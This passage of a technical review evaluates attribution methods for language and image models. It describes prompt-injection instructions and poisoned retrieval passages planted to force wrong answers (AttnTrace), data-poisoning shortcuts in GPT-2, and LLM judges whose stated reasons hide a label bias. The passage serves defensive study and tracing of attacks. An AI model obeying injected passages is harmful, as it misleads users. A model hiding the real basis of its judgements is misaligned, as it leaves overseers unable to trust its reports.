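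$$0.81^{\alpha} + 0.25^{\alpha} + 0.16^{\alpha} + 0.04^{\alpha} = 2 \quad\text{and}\quad 2 \cdot 0.6^{\alpha} + 2 \cdot 0.8^{\alpha} = 2 .$$

The solutions are $\alpha = \tfrac12$ for method A and $\alpha = 2$ for method B. Real prompts rarely have such neat solutions, so Huang and Chan find the exponent by numerical search.

Suppose the model answers as before if both "Japan's" and "capital" are kept, and otherwise behaves as if the prompt were blank. The average Soft-NS is then the probability that both words are kept, and the average Soft-NC is the probability that at least one is dropped.

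| | "Japan's" | "capital" | "city" | "is" | Words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, original | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.26 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Method B, original | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Method A, corrected | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Method B, corrected | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 0.59 |

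Before the correction, method B has the better Soft-NS and almost the same Soft-NC. After it, method A is clearly ahead on both.

A score of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the power, so the correction can't reach a target of one half when a method gives zero to more than half of the words.

### Results on Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan computed the corrected scores for 19 targets from 5% to 95% and took the area under the curve. They used three classification datasets (long film reviews, single-sentence reviews, and yes-or-no questions about a passage) and two generation datasets (why-questions about short stories, and biographies to continue). The table gives the averages over all five. Value Zeroing blanks out one token's representation at a time and measures the effect on the other tokens' representations.

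| Method | Llama 8B, sufficiency | Llama 8B, comprehensiveness | Mistral 7B, sufficiency | Mistral 7B, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | **0.919** | 0.454 | **0.520** |
| DeepLIFT | **0.505** | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | **0.467** | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | **0.467** | 0.490 |
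| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Attention weights | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

No method is clearly best on sufficiency. The best seven are within 0.02 of each other on each model, and their order changes between models. But random scores now come last on both, so the correction fixed the fault that Huang and Chan found.

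Corrected comprehensiveness is less convincing as a test. Random scores beat three real methods on Llama and two on Mistral. Grad-ELLM comes first on both models, but on Llama it would be fourth without the yes-or-no questions, where the nine results range from 1.56 to 2.40. A result above 1 means that dropping some of the words changed the output more than blanking the whole prompt did, so the blank prompt is a doubtful reference point. Huang and Chan also gave Grad-ELLM an advantage by choosing how many network layers it uses for each dataset and model based on its performance on these same metrics.

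Value Zeroing has the lowest comprehensiveness of the nine methods on both models when averaged over the three classification datasets, but the highest on both when averaged over the two generation datasets. The type of task may explain this reversal, but the datasets also differ in subject and length.

ReAGent does poorly here, although it did best in its original study. The metric may not be the only cause, because Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to 32 replacement steps to save computing time, while the original study allowed up to 3,000.

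Most methods beat the random scores only when the target was above one half. This is a poor result for anyone who wants a short explanation, although Huang and Chan note that the models may need more context to do the task. In a further check on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Grad-ELLM narrowly led on comprehensiveness and attention weights led on sufficiency. Random scores again came last on sufficiency but beat three gradient-based methods on comprehensiveness.

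Researchers still use the uncorrected metrics. Pramanik and colleagues used them to rank their method, HETA, far ahead of nine others. Their results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, are also poor evidence for any ranking, because the figures for five of the nine competing methods match, to within rounding, averages over six models that Zhao and Shan had published. Zhao and Shan reported four of those five sets of figures for a different method. For example, the figures for ContextCite are those that Zhao and Shan gave for Input × Gradient.

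### Judging new answers by their meaning

Soft-NC and Soft-NS need access to a model's embeddings and its full distribution over the next token. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models that return only text. The method trains a small network, ESCI, on a model's prompts and responses to learn which prompt sentences go with which response sentences. For any sentence in a response, ESCI selects the prompt sentences that influenced it most.

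To evaluate a selection $x_S$ for a target sentence $y_T$, they give the model only the selected sentences and let it write a new text. They then do the same with only the remaining sentences, $x \setminus x_S$. A function $F$ measures how far each new text retains the target:

$$\text{sufficiency} = F\big(\text{LLM}(x_S),\, y_T\big), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = F\big(\text{LLM}(x \setminus x_S),\, y_T\big).$$

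A good explanation has high sufficiency and, in this version, low comprehensiveness, so the gap between them is large. The main choice for $F$ is an entailment model, which estimates the probabilities that the new text implies the target sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Rezaee and colleagues discard the third probability and rescale the other two to add up to 1. They also tried cosine similarity, which compares sentence embeddings, and the log probability of the original sentence.

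The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on writing biographies from lists of facts. String matching selects the facts whose wording is closest to the target sentence, without using the model.

| Source of the selection | Sufficiency (entailment) | Comprehensiveness (entailment) | Gap (entailment) | Gap (similarity) | Gap (log probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
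| ESCI | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama, asked to explain itself | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| String matching | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random sentences | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Removing the selected facts often left much of the target sentence's meaning in place. Rezaee and colleagues explain that the model can write plausible text from what it learned in training, even though the prompt limits it to the listed facts. Their entailment score may add to the effect. A biography that leaves out a birthplace neither implies nor contradicts a sentence about that birthplace, but the rescaled score must still favour one or the other.

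The ranking depends heavily on $F$. String matching has the smallest positive gap in the table by entailment and by far the largest by log probability, which gives higher scores to selections that contain the original wording. An evaluator who reported only entailment could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about string matching from one who reported only log probability.

The gap also has a fault similar to the one in Soft-NS, because it doesn't account for how many sentences a method selects. Selecting the whole prompt would give nearly the highest possible sufficiency and leave nothing from which to reproduce the target. The random selections were sparse by design, which may explain part of their large negative gap. A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of sentences.

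### When the prompt acts through earlier text

A model often bases one sentence on the prompt and the next on the sentence it has just written. *ContextCite* (2024), which attributes answers to sentences in the prompt, gives the example of a model that writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34 years old. An attribution of the second statement may find no source in the prompt, because the model can work out the age from the first statement.

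Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. They run an ordinary attribution method on every generated sentence and record the influence of each earlier sentence, whether it comes from the prompt or from the answer. They set negative influences to zero and rescale the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. If $A$ is the table of these direct influences, the total influence along all paths is

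$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose the prompt for the age example contains the man's birth date and a remark that he likes chess. The first generated sentence, about his birth, takes 0.9 of its influence from the birth date and 0.1 from the chess remark. The second, about his age, takes 0.8 from the first generated sentence and 0.1 from each prompt sentence. Existing methods keep only the direct influences of the prompt, so both prompt sentences score 0.1. CAGE gives the birth date $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82$ and the chess remark $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.18$.

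Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their deletion test removed sentences from the prompt and measured the probability of the original output. CAGE did better than the direct influences alone in all 120 comparisons on three datasets. The average improvement was 16% on arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two datasets.

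The result of such a test can depend on how the evaluator treats the intermediate text. If "He was born in 1990" stays in the answer, deleting the birth date from the prompt may hardly affect the probability of the sentence about his age, and CAGE would get a poor score even though it correctly credited the birth date. Scoring the whole answer avoids this because deleting the date also makes the sentence about his birth less probable.

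Their other test used arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences inserted. The score, attribution coverage, is the share of relevant sentences whose attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times what each would get if credit were split equally among them. CAGE raised the score in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. But an uninformative explanation can get a perfect score. With three relevant and three irrelevant sentences, the accepted range is 1/6 to 1/2, so an explanation that weights all six equally gives each 1/6 and scores 1. The highest average that Walker and Ewetz report is 0.635. CAGE may also score higher simply because it spreads credit more evenly.

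The rescaling also means that the influences of the prompt sentences always add up to 1, even if the model answered entirely from memory. CAGE therefore can't show that the prompt had no influence.

### Objections to removal tests

In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that removal tests are unreliable for large language models. The paper is about explanations that models write themselves, but its objections apply equally to tests of attributions.

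The same model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the removed words mattered. Evaluators can largely solve this by holding the answer fixed, which avoids random sampling, or by repeating each test with newly generated answers and comparing the changes with those between runs on the full prompt. Rezaee and colleagues averaged three runs, and in their comparison of black-box methods the standard deviations of the entailment results were at most 0.013. These are deviations of averages over a dataset, so individual answers may have varied much more.

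Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that small edits, such as removing a comma, can change a model's answer, and that an unnatural prompt can make the model refuse to respond. To estimate how much editing alone changes the output, the evaluator can remove the same number of randomly chosen words or sentences and check whether removing the highlighted ones has a larger effect. Counting refusals separately would keep them from being mistaken for evidence that the removed words were important.

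Controls don't fully solve the problem, because sentences depend on each other. If an evaluator deletes the sentence that introduces a woman by name, a later sentence beginning with "She" loses its meaning too. ContextCite notes that removing whole sentences can cause this kind of problem.

Scoring an attribution by removing input is hardest to defend when the model may have learned the answer in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may give the same answer without using the input, for instance by predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses one has been removed. They treat an unchanged prediction as possible evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. This inference is risky when a fact, such as a birth date, is in the prompt and the model also learned it in training. If the output stays the same after the date is removed, the model can produce the date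 without the prompt, but it may still have used the prompt when the date was there.

An evaluator can first ask the question without the relevant facts and discard every case where the answer stays the same. Using invented people and places would also prevent the model from answering from memory. However, both approaches restrict the test to questions that the model can't answer from memory. They don't help to explain an answer about a famous person, where the correct attribution may be that nothing in the prompt mattered.

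### Small models and closed models

Most of these tests use small models whose weights anyone can download. Zhao and Shan used models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts. One reason is the computation required. Value Zeroing took about 45 seconds per film review with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and explaining a response with ContextCite takes 32 times as much computation as generating it.

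Another reason is that companies offer most of the strongest models only through an online interface, which often returns text without token probabilities. An evaluator then can't zero the embeddings, compute a Hellinger distance or measure the probability of a fixed answer. The main option left is to generate new answers and compare their meanings, which is the method most affected by chance variation. Stronger models probably also store more facts, so tests on small models may understate how often a model gives the same answer after the evaluator removes the answer's source from the prompt.

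## Can hidden or spurious features be detected in text models?

Removal tests are hard to interpret when a model may be able to produce the answer without the prompt. Planting a cue avoids this problem because the evaluator then knows a cause of the model's answer.

### Planted words in text classification

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted artificial words into three English datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They added new examples, equal to 20% of the original data, in which the artificial words determined the label by one of three rules:

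- **Single word:** one artificial word means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Word in context:** these words determine the label only if a third artificial word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both words appear, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the two-word rules, they also scattered single artificial words through ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that neither word was enough alone.

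They trained two kinds of classifier, an LSTM (an older network that reads text word by word) and BERT (a transformer from 2018). Classifiers trained on the original data did no better than chance at following the rule, but those trained with the planted words followed it on at least 99.7% of test examples, so they must have been using those words.

An attribution's precision is the share of its top-ranked words that were planted. Only the top word counts for the first rule, and the top two count for the others. The table averages the published results over the three datasets.

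| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (its length) | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients, special-token baseline | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
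| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

How the methods compare depends on the model, the rule and the dataset. The plain gradient is the worst method on the LSTM and the best on BERT. On the LSTM, four of the five methods find a single word perfectly and differ only on the harder rules. With the context rule on the LSTM, Gradient × Input scores slightly higher than Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline on single sentences (0.76 versus 0.72) but much lower on full reviews (0.35 versus 0.67).

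Settings that papers often don't report had equally large effects. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length lowered precision on BERT's single-word test from 0.99 to about 0.41.

In the context rule, the third word is a control-flow feature. An attribution that highlights the label word but misses the third word has a precision of 0.5, about what the plain gradient scored on the LSTM. The published figures don't show which of the two words the gradient missed, so they aren't evidence of marginal encoding, but researchers could use the same design to look for it.

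All the scored models relied on the planted words, so a method that highlights any unusual word would score well. Some heat maps similarly highlighted a hospital tag whether or not the model used it.

### Later tests on language models

Sarpong and Commey (2026) still recommend this protocol, but nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on a large language model. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) came closest, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The researchers edited film reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in favourable training reviews and another's only in unfavourable ones. Although the edited reviews made up just 0.3% of the training data, inserting the misleading name into test reviews lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points.

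They then put either the "unfavourable" name or a random name into 1,000 favourable reviews, and measured how well the name's attribution score separated the two versions. The random name is a control, because a method that highlights every name would not separate them. LIME did better than Integrated Gradients, as it also had at finding planted words on BERT. A new method that traces influential attention heads back to words matched LIME on AUROC and produced a wider gap between the two versions' scores. It had an advantage, because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these names.

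In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) planted the cue in the prompt instead of the training data. They used six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt contained worked examples, all but one of which fitted two rules. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling, but turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" can only mean adding two. A good attribution should rank this deciding example highly.

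Removing one example at a time generally worked best, and the plain gradient often did better than Integrated Gradients. Gradient-based methods tended to do worse on larger models, so a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

However, the deciding example did not always cause the answer. On three of the five tasks with competing rules, Gemma-2-2B strongly favored one rule by default. That rule applied to half the questions, and on those the model hardly needed the deciding example, since it was right at least 98% of the time without it. Removal ranked the example first in 50% to 56% of questions on these tasks. Ye and colleagues treat this as a weakness of removal, but some of the "errors" may be correct descriptions of a model that didn't need the example.

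*Would this change your answer?* (2026) avoids this by checking reliance separately for each question. Its cues include a professor's stated opinion and a check mark beside one option. The researchers sample ten answers with the cue and ten without. They count the cue as influential if it raises the share of answers that match it by at least 50 percentage points and as not influential if the share changes by at most 15 points. They discard the cases in between. The wide gap between these thresholds helps compensate for the small samples. If a model chose the answer half the time regardless of the cue, a rise of at least 50 points would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The study tests predictions about how a model would behave, but the same check would suit attributions.

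### Planted passages in long prompts

In a long prompt, the planted cue can be a whole passage that makes the model give a particular wrong answer. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether attribution methods can find such passages after an attack. In one experiment, they inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five random places in documents of more than 10,000 words and divided the documents into 100-word passages. In another, they added five false passages to a database from which the system retrieved 50 passages per question.

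Each method names the five passages that it considers most responsible. If $N$ is the set of named passages and $P$ the set of planted ones,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|N \cap P|}{|N|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|N \cap P|}{|P|}.$$

The highest possible scores depend on how many passages count as planted. If an inserted instruction crosses the boundary between two passages, both count. In the first experiment, AttnTrace's precision of 0.99 and recall of 0.81 imply about six planted passages per document. Its recall was therefore almost as high as possible with five guesses.

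The table gives precision for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset for each kind of attack.

| Method | Inserted instructions | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace (attention, averaged over random subsets of passages) | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| TracLLM (a search that combines several removal methods) | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Each passage tested alone | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.75 |
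| Model asked to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| One passage removed at a time | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Removing one passage at a time does badly here because the remaining planted passages still produce the wrong answer. It did best in Ye and colleagues' experiments, where only one example determined the rule. Testing each passage alone works well here because each can cause the wrong answer on its own, but Wang and colleagues note that it can do much worse when passages work only in combination. Which method does best therefore depends partly on the number of planted copies.

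An evaluator also has to confirm that the attack worked. In a test with three false passages per question, the model gave the attacker's answer 49% of the time, compared with 6% without an attack.

### What a planted passage leaves out

A test with a planted passage only has to establish whether that passage caused the answer, but a real answer may draw a little from many places. Suppose a model summarises a hospital stay using facts from twelve notes. An attribution limited to five passages can't have a recall above 42%, and precision doesn't measure whether it ranked the diagnosis above a minor change of dose. *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark of long-document reasoning, notes that many long-context tests insert or otherwise control the evidence. It uses natural documents with the evidence spread through them, and checks whether a single clue gives away the answer. Because it tests how well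 models reason, researchers would still have to establish which passages a model used before they could score attributions with it.

Planted passages can also be too easy to recognise. The inserted instructions contain the wrong answer word for word, so a text search for that answer would probably find them. Wang and colleagues compared AttnTrace with nine other methods, but none of them is a simple text search. *DATE-LM* (2025) identifies the same problem in tests that trace a model's answers to its training data, where simple word matching can score well because the correct sources share words with the answer.

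This concern is more serious because a method can pass the test without any access to the model that wrote the answer. Wang and colleagues traced answers from GPT-5 using the attention weights of Llama-3.1-8B, and still found 92% of the planted instructions and 97% of the false passages. Tracing answers this way is still useful for investigating an attack.

Having language models mark the evidence in natural text doesn't solve the problem. Pramanik and colleagues used the words that both GPT-4o and GPT-5 had marked as relevant. Agreement with those words measures an attribution's plausibility to two other models, but doesn't show what caused the answer.

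### What does encoding mean when the output is a sequence?

Planted cues test whether an attribution finds a cause, but not whether its choice of inputs itself reveals the answer. Puli and colleagues call this second problem encoding and define it for labels as $y \not\perp\!\!\!\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$, meaning that the label still depends on which inputs were selected, even when their values are known. No published work appears to extend this definition to generated text, so the rest of this subsection is inference.

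For a text generator, the label $y$ is a whole text, and the model defines a probability distribution over possible texts. Any change in that distribution counts as dependence, even a slight increase in the probability of one synonym over another. Almost every explanation that varies with the prompt would then encode a little, so how much it encodes matters more than whether it encodes at all.

Label leakage is a second problem when the model samples its answers. Suppose a prompt asks for either Paris or Rome, and the model picks at random. An attribution for the answer "Rome" highlights "Rome" in the prompt. Because the attribution method had access to the answer, the highlight reveals an outcome that the full prompt doesn't determine.

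**The values, $x_v = a$.** The evaluator has to decide which text the explanation may select. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found that when a model's own earlier words were eligible, they received 29% of the attribution for the next word, compared with 25% for the question. An explanation of "He is 34" could then select the model's earlier sentence "He was born in 1990". That sentence may predict the age so well that knowing it was selected adds nothing to the prediction. The explanation would then pass the test for encoding without showing where in the prompt the birth date came from.

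**The selection, $E_v$.** A table column has the same meaning in every row, but the fifth sentence of one prompt is unrelated to the fifth sentence of another. STRIPE-X needs selections to repeat, and they rarely would, because there are 19,600 ways to choose three sentences from fifty.

STRIPE-X would also need a different weight on its penalty. The penalty measures the information in a yes-or-no fact, whether the explanation selected $v$, so it can't exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats however long the answer is. The EVAL-X part has no such limit because it sums log probabilities over all the tokens. If one explanation makes each of 200 tokens 0.1 nats more predictable than another, its EVAL-X score is 20 nats higher. At a weight of 20, the largest possible penalty is 13.9 nats, too small to offset that difference.

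One substitute is to reduce the answer to a few classes. *Would this change your answer?* does this for a different purpose, using a language model to classify free-form judgements of a person's behaviour as "at fault", "not at fault" or "neither". To apply this to encoding, suppose a prompt contains notes on two patients and an instruction specifying which one to discuss, and the evaluator records only whether the answer recommends stopping a drug. An explanation that shows the relevant note but omits the instruction then has the same structure as the three-bit example, with the instruction as $c$. Merging texts into classes can lower the true penalty but can't raise it, so a clearly positive result is evidence of encoding, while a result of zero doesn't rule out encoding about the rest of the answer.

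Another substitute is to group selections by role, such as "instruction", "first patient's note" and "second patient's note". This requires prompts with a common structure, like the templated reviews in the Llama 3 experiment. For a single unusual prompt, the evaluator could use the version of STRIPE-X that generates new inputs around the selected values. With 100 new inputs and a method as compute-intensive as ContextCite, this would take about as much computation as generating 3,200 answers.

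### Rationales that give away the answer

Language models can also explain an answer in their own words, in a free-text rationale. Such a rationale can state the answer outright, whereas a selection of features encodes it through which parts are selected. The definition of encoding doesn't apply directly to rationales, because they have no selected features whose values could be held fixed. Researchers also use the term "label leakage" for a rationale that states or paraphrases the answer, although a reader may be able to infer everything in it from the full input.

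Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, score how much a rationale helps to predict the answer after discounting such leaks. They first train a small model to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and use Integrated Gradients to find the words it relies on. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. Finally, they train an evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from using whatever differs between them. The score is

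$$\text{RORA} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid x, r) - \log p_0(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $x$ is the question, $r$ the original rationale, and $p_0$ a model that sees only the question.

They compared RORA with three earlier scores. RQ is the gain in accuracy from adding the rationale. LAS, as *REV* (2022) describes it, computes a similar gain separately for rationales that leak the answer and those that don't, then averages the two. REV measures what a rationale adds to a plain restatement of the question and answer. The table gives results for yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse.

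| Score | Human-written facts | Same facts plus the answer | Question and answer restated | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without the leak correction | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

Only the full RORA method scores the useful facts above both empty rationales, and adding the answer to those facts barely changes its score. LAS is undefined when every rationale leaks, because one of its two groups then has no examples.

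REV failed on yes-or-no questions but not on multiple-choice questions, where the possible answers change each time. On the multiple-choice questions, it scored human-written rationales 0.284, restatements 0.013 and bare answers −0.010, which is the right order. Jiang and colleagues explain that REV uses only the rationale, which doesn't determine the label by itself when the options vary. A researcher who had validated REV on multiple-choice questions would have been misled on yes-or-no questions. RORA ranked the rationales sensibly on both kinds of question.

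RORA's scores for individual rationales agreed moderately with human ratings on 229 questions, with a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. The raters judged how much new information a rationale gave beyond restating the question and answer, so their ratings reflect its usefulness to a reader, not its faithfulness to the model. RORA also needs tuning, because restatements still scored well above zero when the threshold for detecting leaks was too lenient, and all the scores fell towards zero when the penalty in the last step was too strong.

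A rationale can score well on RORA and still omit what influenced the model. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the better of two texts, each with a planted sentence about its source. Both preferred texts labelled as human-written to those labelled as written by a language model, and ranked texts labelled as having an unknown origin last. The reasons they gave almost never mentioned the labels.

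## Do results stay the same when only the data type or the model changes?

When studies of different kinds of data disagree about which attribution method is best, they usually also differ in their models, settings and scores, so the data may not be the cause. A few benchmarks hold most of these fixed. They mainly test whether a score ranks attribution methods in the same order, and few include an explanation known to be bad.

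### The same photographs with eight models

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, changed only the model. They applied 13 attribution methods to eight image classifiers, using the same photographs and the same settings for every score. One classifier, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels step by step. The other seven are transformers or hybrids, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the image.

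The table shows how similar each score's ranking of methods was from one model to another. A rank correlation of 1 means that the methods came in the same order on both models, and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated.

| Score | What it measures | Average rank correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | Concentration of the attribution on few pixels | 0.74 |
| Max-sensitivity | Stability when the image changes slightly | 0.38 |
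| Pointing Game | Whether the top pixel falls in a box around the object | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | Match with changes in output, removing pixels in order | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Match with changes in output, removing random pixels | −0.02 |

Nishankar and colleagues report the figure for the Pointing Game. The others follow from the Friedman statistics $\chi^2$ that they give for the $k = 11$ methods that work on all $N = 8$ models:

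$$\bar\rho = \frac{\chi^2/(k-1) - 1}{N - 1}.$$

Only the sparseness ranking stayed largely the same across the eight models, and sparseness is weak evidence of quality. LIME had the most concentrated maps on seven of the models, partly because it scores whole patches instead of single pixels. The rankings on the two scores meant to measure faithfulness changed the most.

Faithfulness Correlation didn't separate the methods. Its averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and a statistical test found no evidence that any method differed from the others. Yet in Selbæk and Hammer's tests on tables, the same score was higher for an intact explanation than for a damaged one at least 94% of the time. Those tests used a different kind of comparison, but the number of features may also matter. Each perturbation of a photograph changed 224 of its 50,176 pixels, less than half a per cent, which may be too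 few to affect the output measurably. Replacing one column of a table with few columns changes a much larger share of the input.

Most of the change in the Pointing Game came from Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer whose attention uses less compute than standard attention. A randomly chosen pixel scores about 0.61 because the boxes are large. If we recalculate the rank correlation between these two models without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, it rises from 0.17 to 0.87, and the average over all pairs of models rises from 0.35 to 0.60.

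Grad-CAM also fails on EfficientViT-B2 under a stricter score, the share of the attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline. It scored 0.27, while a random map scores 0.18. On Swin-B, another transformer, it scored only 0.51 despite a perfect Pointing Game score. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models. Both the stricter score and the Pointing Game measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

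The rankings may also contain more noise than the stated sample of 1,000 images suggests. For three of the models, all 33 Pointing Game scores are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 images. The Faithfulness Correlation averages vary about as much as averages over 50 images would. Noise lowers a rank correlation even when the true order is the same. The models also ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size may explain some of the changes.

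### Images, volumes and point clouds

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) varies both the model and the type of data. Its benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics to images, volumes (three-dimensional scans) and point clouds (objects represented as points in space). It uses three datasets and three models for each data type. The image datasets include everyday photographs and retinal scans.

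Within one data type, the rankings mostly stayed the same across datasets and models. The main exceptions between models were Grad-CAM and its relatives, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. This is consistent with Nishankar and colleagues' rankings, which also agree much better when the Grad-CAM family is excluded.

The rankings changed substantially between data types. Averaged over 11 faithfulness metrics, LIME ranked 14.7 out of 17 on images, 8.8 out of 17 on volumes and 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds, where it was the best method. Klein and colleagues applied 14 methods to both images and point clouds. In their results, the methods' average faithfulness ranks on these two data types have a correlation of about −0.1, so the image ranks did not predict the point cloud ranks.

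Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, has been recommended as a first choice in many situations, but on point clouds it tied for eighth place out of 14 on faithfulness.

These changes may also come from differences in how LIME and the metrics were applied to each type of data. LIME treated a block of 16 by 16 pixels as one feature in an image, but a single point as one feature in a point cloud. Deleting a point would change the size of the input, so some metrics moved it to the centre of the object instead. For insertion scores, the starting image was a blurred copy, while the starting volume or point cloud contained random noise.

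In LATEC, Klein and colleagues also adjusted a metric's settings when its scores barely distinguished the methods. This makes a benchmark more informative, but it hides cases where a metric with its original settings would have failed on the new data. *DeepFaith* (2025), which proposes one explanation framework for all kinds of data, also uses separate settings for photographs, retinal scans, text and tables in its ten faithfulness metrics.

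Three of the metrics may not have worked on volumes at all. Faithfulness Correlation, Faithfulness Estimate and a third correlation-based metric gave identical rankings of all 17 methods on volumes, mostly matching the order in which the results list them. On images and point clouds, the three rankings differ. One explanation is that the metrics gave tied or undefined scores on volumes, and sorting then left the methods in their listed order. Klein and colleagues don't discuss this, but if this explanation is right, more than a quarter of the faithfulness results for volumes carry no information.

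Even where the metrics worked, they often disagreed. On point clouds, different faithfulness metrics gave the same method different ranks. For the two convolutional models, where 11 methods were available, these ranks had standard deviations of 2.9 and 3.0 places, compared with about 3.2 for random ranks. For the transformer, with 14 methods, the standard deviation was 3.6, compared with about 4.0 for random ranks. On images, the metrics agreed in most cases about Expected Gradients and two versions of SHAP. For four other methods, including DeepLIFT, they agreed significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases.

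LATEC doesn't cover text. Klein and colleagues argue that language has its own attribution methods and metrics, which makes a large-scale comparison infeasible.

### Photographs and film reviews

In *M4*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) made a smaller comparison of this kind, using photographs and film reviews. They combined several metrics into one score, which is positive when a method did better than average on a given model. The table averages their results for the five methods they applied to both image and text transformers. Scores are comparable only within a column.

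| Method | Four image transformers | Five text transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional explanations, version H | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Bidirectional explanations, version T | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| SmoothGrad | −1.0 | −4.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.7 | 1.1 |
| Generic Attribution | −3.3 | 0.1 |

Bidirectional explanations and Generic Attribution are designed for transformers. Integrated Gradients moved from fourth place on images to first on text, while SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, came last on every text model. Li and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad does poorly on text because it is hard to choose the right amount of noise for word embeddings. If so, the ranking changed because SmoothGrad's explanations were worse, not because the evaluation failed. With only five methods, a few changes of place can also make two rankings look unrelated.

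The image and text evaluations differed slightly. One of the five metrics tests whether an attribution highlights coloured patches that the researchers planted in the training images, and the text experiments had no equivalent test.

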